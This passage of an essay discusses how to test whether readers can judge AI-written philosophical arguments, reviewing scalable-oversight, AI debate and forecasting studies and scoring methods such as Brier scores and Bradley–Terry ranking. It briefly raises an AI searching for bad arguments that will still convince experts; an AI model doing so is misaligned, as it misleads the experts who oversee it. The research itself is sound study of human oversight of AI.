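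Bowman and colleagues also relaxed the original design. They used the questions' official answers in place of experts, and showed participants the correct answer after each question to help them learn which strategies worked. A philosophy test shouldn't give this feedback, because it would teach readers what the panel likes.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues later reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and found a less impressive explanation for the result on exam questions. People who ended up with the right answer had sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. A second dataset from the same team showed a larger gap. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer on the rest, gaining little from cross-examining it. The message counts alone don't prove this, since people probably also talk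 longer about questions they find hard.

A rough calculation suggests that the simple strategy could produce a score of about 75% on the exam, which is what the assisted participants scored. If people either know an answer or guess among the four options, a score of 57% means they know about 43% of the answers. If they accept the AI's answer on everything else, and it is right 57% of the time there too, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%. The same calculation for the stories gives about 72%, somewhat below the actual 77%, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between message counts and accuracy on that task. The AI was probably weaker on the questions people didn't know, so the calculation probably overestimates what the strategy would score. Still, participants could have reached the exam result with very little evaluation of the AI's reasoning.

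Similarly, a philosophy reader who already shares the panel's opinions on ethics, for example, could rely on those opinions for the ethical arguments and on the AI for the others. They might then beat the deference baseline without following any of the arguments.

### Harder questions and online research

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about. In both, the AI answered about 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually, but not always, right.

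In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They gave a first answer, talked to GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Half of them also read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers before the conversation. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the AI's answer would have given 75%.

The AI was wrong on one of each participant's four questions, or 192 in total. Participants got 72 of these right (37.5%), and the overall figures imply that they got about 82% of the other questions right. They were therefore roughly twice as likely to reject the AI's answer when it was wrong as when it was correct. To outperform the AI, they needed to be more than three times as likely.

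Even the count of 72 successes overstates how well people caught errors. In 20, the AI switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. In four others, participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. Recchia and colleagues credit the participants' questioning in 40 cases, where people got the AI to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. In a philosophy test, the AI's verdict and reasons should stay fixed, so that the tester knows what each reader was accepting or rejecting.

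Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly change overall accuracy (73%, against 69% for the group that didn't see them), but it clearly helped when the AI was wrong. People who saw both arguments also moved about a third less towards the AI's answer, measured in log-odds. The researchers did not plan the comparison limited to the AI's errors, so it needs repeating. This group's probability estimates were also less accurate overall. Someone who trusts an AI that is right three times out of four will make fairly good estimates, even without ever noticing its mistakes.

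For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer to each question, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. One group also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. This group got 73% right and the other got 74%, so the lists didn't help, and again neither group beat the AI. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help a non-expert.

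More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer, offered to the last 39 participants, didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. People may have become more confident whenever they confirmed any of the AI's claims, including claims unrelated to its mistake.

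The evidence could also have been misleading, since a question that an AI gets wrong may be one where a quick search suggests the wrong answer. Either explanation is a problem for an open-book philosophy test, because a reader who looks up an AI's argument will usually find that its quotations and summaries are accurate, and may then trust an inference that nothing they found supports.

Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to say whether seeing the AI's answers lowered scores in the main study, but the spread suggests that readers differ widely in how well they check things for themselves.

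The failure to beat the AI fits a broader pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and others' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better only when the people alone were more accurate than the AI.

### Hearing both sides

Later studies also tested the effect of showing people both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. In some sessions two AIs argued opposite sides, and in others a single AI adviser defended a side chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after the debates and fell from 61% to 60% after sessions with the single adviser.

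The sessions with one adviser make a useful comparison with the first study by Recchia and colleagues. These figures follow from the numbers that the two teams published:

| | Deference baseline | Readers overall | Readers when AI right | Readers when AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | 75% | 71% | 82% | 38% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 49% | 60% | 84% | 37% |

One group of readers finished four points below the baseline and the other finished 11 points above it, yet they were almost equally good at telling the AI's errors from its correct answers. The second group did better compared with the baseline because its AI defended the wrong side about half the time. A tester could therefore make any group of readers look good by pairing them with an AI that is wrong often enough.

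*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with people. The 507 participants judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". About half started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among those who judged a claim after reading a debate about it between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among those who talked to a single adviser, it went from 51% to 49%. When the researchers combined several people's post-debate answers in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy reached 65%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not raise accuracy further.

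These gains are relative to people's own first answers, and guessing would have given 50% accuracy. The human part of the experiment had no arm in which the AI simply answered the questions, but Carro and colleagues also tested AI models as judges. One of them, GPT-5.2, picked the correct claim 85% of the time before reading any debate. Debate improved people's judgement, but they would have done much better by asking GPT-5.2 and accepting its answer.

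In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published study in which any such method helped human judges more than a modern AI arguing for its own preferred answer did. The experiment by Carro and colleagues isn't such a study, because its single adviser also defended an assigned answer. Some recent work on sandwiching hardly involves human readers. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied how non-experts can specify a website they want built, but another AI played the non-expert in most of their tests.

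### Experts who know no more than the AI

All these experiments used questions with known answers. A panel's verdicts can replace those answers only if the panel judges arguments better than the AI does. In 2021, a commenter under Cotra's post raised a related problem, writing that people largely agree on the standards for judging medical advice, so success there would not address the metaethical difficulties of building an AI that does good things.

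If the AI is a better judge than the panel, good readers can score badly on the test. Suppose the panel is wrong about 10% of the objections and the AI about 5%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 14% of the objections, and the AI will be right in about two thirds of those cases, though the test counts them all as AI errors. A perfect reader would match the panel on only 32% of these supposed errors, while a reader who shared all of the panel's mistakes would match it on 100%. Overall scores would hide most of this difference, since a perfect reader would score 90% and a reader who always agreed with the AI would score 86%.

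One reply is to choose specialist topics, where the experts are more likely to know something the AI doesn't. A scholar who has spent years on a medieval logician may notice that an AI has misread a key term, and someone who works on a narrow problem in decision theory may know that a proposed solution failed long ago. AI systems are improving quickly, though, so a tester would have to check that the experts still know more. For example, the panel could read the AI's reasons after recording their own verdicts, and the tester could drop every item on which the AI persuades them. The remaining disagreements would be better evidence of AI errors, although some might remain only because the experts are stubborn. Specialist topics may also test knowledge of the literature more than judgement, so a reader who does well on medieval logic could still be a poor judge of arguments about free will.

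Another option is to create the gap artificially. A second commenter under Cotra's post suggested taking people who could do the task and giving them too little time or information. Bowman and colleagues did this with the five-minute limit on their stories. In a philosophy test, researchers could give some philosophers ten minutes and an AI, and give others with similar training a week to study and discuss the same argument. This would show whether the AI helps readers reach the conclusions they would have reached with more time. It wouldn't reveal mistakes that philosophers still make after a week of thought.

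### Adopting the panel's school

Readers can also match a panel by learning how its members think. If most of the panel are utilitarians who give little weight to appeals to intuition, a reader who marks down every such appeal will score well. AI help makes this easier, because a reader can ask the AI what philosophers of a certain kind would say without considering whether they would be right. Even a reader who knows nothing about the panel may find shortcuts. Cooper and colleagues warn that the AI-written critiques in their dataset are disproportionately weak, and suspect it wouldn't be hard to do well just by picking up on such patterns.

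A tester can focus on the objections where both rival schools disagree with the AI, as well as scoring readers against each school separately. If utilitarians and Kantians both reject an objection that the AI rated as successful, a reader can't get the item right just by siding with one school. There may be few such items, so the tester would have to start with far more than 100 arguments. The two schools may also share assumptions that a philosopher from a third tradition would reject.

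## Predicting what experts will later think

An expert panel's verdicts show what a few people thought at one time, and those people may change their minds after further thought. A tester can therefore ask readers to study an argument and an objection to it, then state how likely experts are to accept the objection at some later date. The tester scores this forecast when that date arrives. A reader who sees a problem before the experts do gets credit for it if the experts see it by then.

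The wait between a prediction and the experts' later judgment could be days, years or decades. In the shortest version, experts rate an objection separately, discuss it and rate it again, as in Cooper and colleagues' study. Readers see the initial ratings and predict the final average. Suppose three experts give an objection 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, and the expert who gave 0.2 noticed that the objection misreads the argument. A reader who also notices this will expect the average to fall from 0.53 towards 0.2. A reader who knows only that discussion brings ratings closer together will expect them to converge on 0.53, leaving the average unchanged. The tester should hide the experts' names, because a reader who knew that the dissenter was a student of the other two might forecast well without considering the objection.

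### Scoring a forecast

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether most of the panel will accept an objection, the usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the reader stated, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the reader really believes that the probability is q, the score they should expect from stating p is

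(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The expected score is lowest when p = q, so readers do best by reporting the probability they believe, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. A reader who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

When the forecast is a percentage, such as the share of philosophers who will hold a view, the tester can square the error in the same way. But a small error means little if opinion hardly moves, so the tester also needs a comparison with someone who predicts no change:

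skill = 1 − (reader's squared error / squared error of the no-change forecast)

Suppose a view moves from 40% to 46% and a reader predicted 45%. The reader's squared error is 1 and the no-change forecast's is 36, so the reader's skill on that item is 1 − 1/36, or about 0.97. A skill of 0 means the reader did only as well as the no-change forecast, and a negative value means they did worse.

With several items, the tester should add up the squared errors before dividing. Suppose a second view moves from 60% to 61% and the same reader predicted 64%. The reader's squared error is 9, compared with 1 for predicting no change, so their skill on this item is −8. Averaging the two skills gives about −3.5, which makes a decent forecaster look very poor. Pooling the errors gives 1 − 10/37, or about 0.73.

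### How far the profession moved in eleven years

The best record of changes in philosophical opinion comes from the PhilPapers Surveys, which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020. Members of 99 leading departments, 931 in all, answered the first survey, which had 30 questions such as "God: theism or atheism?" (*What Do Philosophers Believe?*, 2014). The 2020 survey repeated those questions and added 70 new ones. Bourget and Chalmers then compared the 2009 results with the answers of 648 respondents from 100 similar departments in 2020.

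They measured each view's "swing", the change in its share of respondents relative to the average share of all the answers on offer. These were the largest:

| View | Swing, 2009–2020 |
|---|---|
| Invariantism: the standards for "knowing" something are the same in every conversation | −7.5 |
| Non-classical logic | +6.7 |
| Contextualism: those standards vary with the conversation | +5.1 |
| Externalism about moral motivation: someone can judge an act wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it | +4.4 |
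| There is a priori knowledge, which doesn't depend on experience | +4.3 |
| Humeanism about laws: laws of nature only summarise what happens | +4.3 |

Among people who answered both surveys, most swings were under two points. Someone who predicted no change for this group would have been within eight points on every view.

Small real changes are also hard to distinguish from chance variation in who replies. For surveys of this size, the difference between the two results for a typical view has a standard error of roughly two points. Suppose that real shifts are typically three points and each survey has a standard error of 1.5. The no-change forecast then has an expected squared error of 3² + 1.5² + 1.5² = 13.5. A forecaster who knew the profession's true opinion in the second year would still have an expected squared error of 1.5² = 2.25, and so a skill of only about 0.83.

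The tester also has to decide in advance whose opinions will determine whether a forecast was right. In 2009, 14.6% of the respondents were theists. The headline figure for 2020 is 18.9%, but it covers a much broader group of philosophers and leaves out people who skipped the question, so the increase doesn't show that theism became more common. Bourget and Chalmers also found in 2009 that the answers of specialists and non-specialists differed by 9.3 points on average, once they excluded answers such as "undecided". That is more than the largest change between 2009 and 2020, although the scales aren't quite the same.

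Broad labels are another problem, because a forecast about "contextualism" depends partly on how future respondents will interpret the word. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers accept the common complaint that the answer options in the 2020 survey were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

### What philosophers know about one another's views

To predict how expert opinion will change, a reader has to know what experts think now, and philosophers often don't know what their colleagues think. Alongside the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers ran a "metasurvey" in which philosophers estimated how their colleagues would answer. The 216 respondents from the leading departments were off by 14.8 percentage points on average, after the researchers removed "other" answers from both the estimates and the results. Other professional philosophers were off by an average of 16.7 points.

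Respondents shared some of the errors. On average, they estimated that 68% of philosophers who took a side considered aesthetic value subjective, when 46% did. They expected an even split on whether there is a real distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, but 71% accepted it. The community got the leading view wrong on four of the 30 questions. It was almost exactly right on Newcomb's problem, estimating 60.0% for two-boxing when the result was 59.6%.

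The published figures can also be compared with guessing 50:50 every time. On the 21 questions with two answers, that strategy would have given an average error of 17.4 points. The average individual error was about 16.5, so the typical philosopher did only slightly better than someone with no information. The average of everyone's guesses had an error of only 10.0 points, because many of the individual mistakes cancelled out.

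These philosophers had little reason to try hard. Bourget and Chalmers explain in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that they considered a prize for the most accurate respondent but didn't want to encourage guessing. PhilPapers dropped the metasurvey in 2020 because the first survey's results had become well known, which would have made the guesses less interesting. A tester who asked readers to forecast opinion in 2035 without telling them today's figures would mostly be measuring who knew those figures, so every reader should see the current distribution first.

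### Objections that last

Lasting acceptance of an objection would be better evidence of its quality than a small swing in a survey, but it can take decades to establish and may still be disputed. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and many philosophers regard them as a model of a successful objection. Yet in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 23% of the philosophers randomly assigned this question still accepted the definition or leaned towards it. Someone who predicted in 1963 that most philosophers would reject the definition would have been right, unless they had put the share at 80% or more.

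Testers could use old debates to avoid waiting for experts to reach a view. They might give readers an obscure exchange from the 1970s and ask which objections later philosophers came to accept. But readers familiar with the literature may already know the outcome, and others could find it by asking an AI. This approach would work only for debates that were important enough for experts to have reached a view but are too obscure for readers to know how they ended.

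### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

Researchers can also shorten the wait by using more careful opinion in place of later opinion. The research organisation Ought developed this idea for training AI. Its *Predicting Slow Judgments* points out that a careful judgement might take five hours, so collecting many of them would be extremely expensive. Researchers can instead collect many quick judgements and a few slow ones, and train a model to predict the slow ones.

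In a philosophy test, the experts could spend ten minutes on each of 100 arguments and then study a random 20 of them for five hours each. Readers would forecast the experts' verdict after careful study for all 100 arguments, without knowing which 20 the experts will study. This would take each expert about 117 hours, instead of the 500 needed to study every argument, and the tester could score the readers within weeks.

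Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried the method on questions with known answers. More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgements. Some compared quantities, for instance whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and gave a probability after 15 seconds, another after a further minute, and a third after up to three minutes more. Others judged statements by American politicians, with more time and permission to search the web. Algorithms then tried to predict people's slow answers:

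| Prediction method | Error on quantities | Error on political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Always predict the correct answer, with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |

The error is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the probabilities people stated. The best algorithm has a skill of 0.29 on quantities and 0.10 on political statements, relative to the 50% forecast. It pooled different people's answers to the same question and ignored the question's wording, so it achieved this modest success without any understanding of the subject.

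The last row is more troubling for a philosophy test. A forecaster who knew every correct answer and expected people to give those answers confidently would have done much worse than one who always predicted 50%, because people often remained unsure or got the answer wrong. Likewise, a reader with perfect philosophical judgement could forecast poorly if they overestimated how quickly experts would agree with them.

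Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues say their dataset has serious limitations. Extra time changed people's answers less than the team had hoped, and half of the participants answered five questions or fewer in each task. The team couldn't rule out that the best two thirds of participants on the questions about quantities were equally skilled, which would be a fatal weakness in a test meant to compare individuals. They recommend tasks on which a little more work gives a slightly better answer, and responses that carry more information than a probability for a true-or-false question. Rating philosophical arguments on a scale might suit the method better, but none of their questions were philosophical. They also asked researchers to judge machine-learning papers, which is closer to evaluating arguments, but too few volunteers took part.

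### Predicting another group's median

Some questions can't be settled even by waiting, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to look for the truth, the best strategy is to look for it too. The method is a form of peer prediction, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers.

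In the first experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten short-term outcomes, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for forecasts closest to the real outcomes. Another competed for prizes for forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. A control group was entered in a lottery instead. The main measure compared people's middle estimates with the outcomes. On this measure, the two competing groups did about equally well, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group scored on real outcomes did slightly better.

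The second experiment had no correct answers to compare with. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams had no contact, yet their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for American deaths in 2020 was 280,000, below the actual figure of almost 379,000.

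Reciprocal scoring also has a weakness that would matter more in philosophy. If everyone gives the same lazy answer, nobody can gain by working harder. Karger and colleagues show that this problem disappears if forecasters know that at least one person will make a serious effort and all believe that serious effort leads to the same answer. Philosophers can't safely assume the second condition holds, because a utilitarian and a Kantian may both work hard on an argument about promises and end up disagreeing more.

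Scoring readers on how well they predict another group's verdict can also discourage them from reporting a flaw that the group may miss. Suppose each member of the group has an independent 10% chance of noticing the flaw. Karger and colleagues calculate that a team of 50 would almost certainly find it, since the chance that everyone misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a philosophy panel of five, that chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so a reader who noticed the flaw would usually do better to predict the mistaken verdict. In the second experiment, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they estimated the average difference at only 15%.

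Testers can reduce these problems by having readers predict the verdict of a separate expert panel whose members have no reason to guess what the readers will say. Readers should also give their own rating of the argument, so they can disagree with the panel without lowering their score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest extending reciprocal scoring to questions such as how insightful an explanation is. Judging insight is much closer to rating a philosophical argument than forecasting deaths is, but readers could still score well by learning the panel's tastes.

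### Insight or knowledge of philosophers' habits?

A forecaster can sometimes predict how philosophers' opinions will change without reading any arguments. In 2009, Humeanism about laws was the view most strongly associated with being younger (r = 0.146). Anyone who expected younger philosophers to replace older ones could have predicted its rise by 2020. The same reasoning would have wrongly predicted a rise for invariantism, which was also more popular among younger philosophers but had the largest fall of any view.

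The metasurvey also suggests that part of the skill is familiarity with a particular community. Accuracy was modestly correlated with being younger (r = 0.286) and with having an American doctorate (r = 0.21). Philosophers underestimated the popularity of their own views by 2.5 points on average, so a tester can't assume that forecasters project their opinions onto others.

The tester can separate what readers already know from what they learn from the argument by asking for two forecasts. Readers make the first after seeing only the topic and the current level of support, and can revise it after reading the new argument. In the earlier example, support for a view rises from 40% to 46%, so a forecast of no change has a squared error of 36. A reader who predicts 43% before reading and 45% afterwards reduces the error to 9 using background knowledge, and then to 1 after reading. Only 8 of the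 total improvement of 35 came from the argument. Across many items, the improvement after reading is the better measure of evaluation, although a reader might still revise a forecast because they recognise an argument as fashionable rather than because they think it is good.

A more direct approach is to ask readers why experts will change their minds. If a reader predicts that support will fall because a premise is ambiguous, and the experts later give that reason, the forecast is much stronger evidence of insight. This is practical for a panel that discusses arguments for a few days, but less so for a whole profession, whose members rarely explain why they changed a survey answer.

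### Does philosophical opinion approach the truth?

A reader may correctly predict what experts will later think, but the experts may be wrong. How much this matters depends on whether philosophers tend to move towards the truth. Chalmers, in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), measures progress mainly by convergence to the truth on the big questions, and finds less such convergence in philosophy than in the hard sciences. If he is right, a shift of a few percentage points in philosophers' views on free will is weak evidence about free will, and predicting that shift accurately is weak evidence of good judgement.

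Daniel Stoljar is more optimistic. In *Philosophical Progress* (2017), he argues that philosophers have solved many of the big problems of the past. He says people overlook this because new problems on the same topic replace the old ones, and they mistake the continuing topic for a single unsolved problem. In the 2020 survey, 42% of philosophers said there was a lot of progress in philosophy, 47% a little and 4% none.

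The small swings between 2009 and 2020 don't settle the dispute. Stoljar can reply that philosophers may have answered several narrower questions within a topic such as "physicalism or non-physicalism?" while the overall split stayed the same. Chalmers can reply that those narrower answers are not what most people hoped philosophy would provide. Stoljar's distinction is useful to testers whichever of them is right. Readers should forecast whether experts will accept a specific objection to a specific argument, because later agreement about the objection is more likely to reflect its quality than a shift between broad schools is.

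### When AI arguments move the experts

AI-written arguments could also change the opinions that readers are trying to forecast. Experts may accept an AI's new objection because it is good, and a reader who predicted this deserves credit. But experts might also accept a bad argument because it is persuasive. Cooper and colleagues mention several studies of how persuasive AI-written arguments are, all with non-experts, so it is unclear how easily AI could move professional philosophers.

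The effect wouldn't have to be large to distort the test. Suppose most philosophers use similar AI assistants, which tend to favour a view that 40% of the profession holds. If one in a hundred of its opponents switches each year as a result, after eleven years the view will have the support of

100% − 60% × 0.99¹¹ ≈ 46%

This is as large as the shift in the worked example, and close to the largest shifts in the PhilPapers results. A reader who asked an AI to choose a view, then predicted that support for it would rise, would get a very high skill score without judging any argument.

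For short forecasts, the tester can keep the experts away from AI until they have given their final ratings. This is impossible for forecasts that span years, but the tester can record the leading AI systems' opinions at the start and calculate how well someone would score by always predicting that the experts will move towards those opinions. Readers who can't beat that score may have learned only which opinions the AI favours. The problem is harder if an AI has searched for arguments that experts will find convincing, as Dai fears. A reader who realises that such an argument is bad but will convince the experts can score well only by predicting that it will convince them.

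## Blinded ranking of arguments

Readers who forecast expert opinion sometimes have to predict that a bad argument will succeed. A tester can avoid this by asking them to rank several arguments by how good they themselves think each one is. Some readers will be tempted to rank the arguments by who wrote them, so the tester hides whether each came from a philosopher or an AI.

### Running the comparison

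The tester first collects arguments on a single question, such as whether we can wrong the dead. With more than one question, readers may favour whichever topic interests them. The arguments should all support the same conclusion, because otherwise readers can rank them by how much they like the conclusions. The tester also must decide in advance how to choose the AI-written arguments. Someone who asks an AI for fifty and keeps the best five will get much stronger material than someone who keeps the first five.

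Next, the tester removes names, acknowledgements, unusual formatting and anything else that reveals the author. One person or AI then rewrites all the arguments in a common style and at a similar length. The rewriter may fix a bad step or add one, so experts need to check that each new version makes the same claims as the original. Rewriting can also remove real differences in quality by making a muddled argument as clear as a well-written one. To find out how much the rewriting affects the rankings, the tester can give some readers the originals.

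Readers then see two arguments at a time, in random order, and choose the better one. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) explains that choosing between two items is easier than scoring each one and produces more consistent answers. It also distinguishes several meanings of "better". An argument can be logically better because its premises are more acceptable, relevant and sufficient, rhetorically better because it is more likely to persuade, or dialectically better because it does more to resolve a disagreement. A philosophy test should ask which argument gives better reasons for its conclusion, or some readers will choose the more persuasive one.

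Readers don't have to judge every possible pair of arguments, which would mean 45 pairs for ten arguments and 190 for twenty. Ocampo and colleagues used a collection of 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics, in which people had compared 13,952 pairs, roughly a third of those possible within the topics.

The tester should repeat some pairs later in the test with the order reversed. A reader who always chooses the argument on the left will contradict themselves on every repeat. After the last pair, readers say whether they recognised any of the arguments and guess who wrote each one. Asking this earlier would encourage them to think about authorship while they are still ranking.

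### From choices to a ranking

The usual way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each argument i a strength θᵢ and assumes that the chance of someone preferring i to j depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

| Gap in strength | Chance that the stronger argument wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
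| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the choices. Suppose 100 readers compare three arguments, and 73 prefer A to B and 73 prefer B to C. Each gap in strength is then about 1, so A should be about 2 above C, and about 88 readers should prefer A to C. If only 60 do, a single scale doesn't describe these arguments well. Perhaps A is more rigorous than B and B is clearer than C, but many readers prefer C to A because C makes a more important point. The tester should then ask about rigour and importance separately.

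Ocampo and colleagues count a tie as one win for each argument. An argument that wins every comparison would get an infinite strength, which the tester can prevent by adding half an imaginary win for each argument in every pair.

The ranking describes the arguments as these readers see them, and doesn't reveal which readers are good judges. To measure a reader, the tester can add a number a for that reader's ability:

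P(reader prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θᵢ − θⱼ))

A reader with a = 0 is guessing. A reader with a = 2 prefers the stronger of two arguments 88% of the time when the gap between them is 1, and a reader with a negative a tends to prefer the weaker one. But the tester can estimate only the product of a and the gap from a reader's choices. Someone who chooses A over B 88% of the time might be a good judge comparing two similar arguments, an average judge comparing two very different ones, or, if B is the better argument, a bad judge. The tester therefore needs independent evidence about which argument is better.

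### Fixing the right order

A tester can get this evidence by damaging an argument in known steps. The tester might first remove the reply to a minor objection, then add a flaw to a supporting example, and then add one to the main inference. Each version keeps the earlier damage, so the tester doesn't have to decide which flaw is worst. The damage should start small, because another mistake may not make an argument worse if it already fails completely.

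As with clean twins, no reader should see two versions of the same argument. The tester can instead pair different arguments and vary which one has the damage. Half the readers choose between an intact A and a damaged B, and the other half between a damaged A and an intact B. Suppose 80% of the first group and 45% of the second prefer the intact argument. In the Bradley–Terry model these percentages correspond to gaps of 1.39 and −0.20:

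(strength of A − strength of B) + damage = 1.39

(strength of B − strength of A) + damage = −0.20

Adding the equations and halving the result gives a damage of about 0.59. If A and B were equally good, readers would prefer the intact argument about 64% of the time. Most of the first group's apparent success came from people liking A better anyway. To score an individual reader, the tester needs many such pairs and should randomly choose which argument to damage in each. The score is the share of pairs in which the reader prefers the intact argument.

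A panel of experts can also set the order by making the same blinded comparisons. This works for arguments that nobody has damaged, but experts may agree less than the tester hopes. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people with expertise in computer science or AI to compare AI-written research reports. Five people judged each of ten pairs without knowing which method had produced which report. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, although with so few pairs the true figure could be from 54% to 80%.

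When experts often disagree, the highest score a reader can expect is lower. Suppose that in each pair, 70% of experts would choose the same report. Two experts would then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, as in the study. A reader who always picked the more popular report would match any one expert only 70% of the time, and the majority of a five-person panel about 84% of the time. The AI judge's 68% is therefore close to the 70% maximum. These were machine-learning reports, and philosophers might agree more or less about arguments, so a tester who plans to use a panel should measure its agreement on a few dozen pairs before recruiting readers.

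The last kind of evidence is the reader's consistency. If a reader makes the same choice on 82% of repeated pairs, the same calculation suggests that they choose the argument they usually favour about 90% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The tester can also look for circles, in which a reader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A reader who tossed a coin for every pair would produce a circle in a quarter of sets of three arguments.

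A tester can identify careless readers by their inconsistent choices, but consistent choices do not show that a reader judges well, because a reader can consistently prefer the worse argument. Circular preferences, in which a reader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, are not always a mistake, because the reader may have good reasons to value rigour in one comparison and importance in another. The tester should treat consistency as a minimum requirement and use damaged arguments or a panel to check whether a reader's stable preferences are good.

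### Can readers tell who wrote an argument?

Blinding fails if readers can recognise AI writing. The best-known experiment on this in philosophy is dated because it used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, trained the model further on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. They asked Dennett ten questions, such as what a "self" is, and collected four answers from the model to each question.

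Dennett's answers were between 40 and 122 words long. The researchers discarded any machine answer that was more than five words shorter than Dennett's answer to the same question, and they standardised details such as quotation marks. They never discarded an answer for poor quality. For two of Dennett's longer answers, they needed 16 and 22 attempts to get four usable responses.

Experts on Dennett picked out the real answers more often than chance, but much less often than the researchers had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than guessing.

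The researchers asked the experts to identify Dennett's answers, not to choose the best ones, so the result doesn't show that the experts were bad judges of philosophy. The researchers used detection as an indirect measure of quality, which they considered hard to measure directly. But an expert might recognise one of Dennett's favourite phrases without thinking about the argument, or correctly judge that an answer is poor and still believe that Dennett wrote it. The experiment does suggest that a tester can hide the author of a short passage from many specialists, at least when an AI is imitating one person. This may not work for a ten-page essay, which contains more clues.

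A second group of experiments tested whether people's beliefs about the author affect their opinion of the text. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) collected yes-or-no decisions, each with a short justification, in 60 scenarios. Some scenarios were moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, and some were everyday choices, such as when to buy a computer. People wrote half of the justifications and versions of GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. Another 230 people then read about 45 responses each, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They earned five cents for each correct guess.

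*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), a later version of the study, reports that participants correctly guessed whether a human or an AI had written a response more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. They agreed less with responses they believed an AI had written, whoever the real author was. Yet they had no overall preference for the human responses, and they preferred the AI's in particularly difficult moral scenarios.

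Garcia and colleagues describe this as a bias against AI, and it may partly be one, but the participants decided for themselves which responses to attribute to an AI. Someone who found a justification cold or silly might have concluded for that reason that a machine wrote it, so the disagreement would have caused the belief about the author. Participants tended to disagree with responses that weighed costs against benefits. The researchers suggest that this may be because people expect an AI to reason that way, which fits either explanation.

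A tester can separate the effect of a label from the quality of an argument by assigning labels at random. The tester tells half the readers that a philosopher wrote the argument and the other half that an AI did. Any systematic difference between the two groups' ratings must come from the label. Afterwards, the tester should tell readers that some of the labels were false.

### How much style can hide

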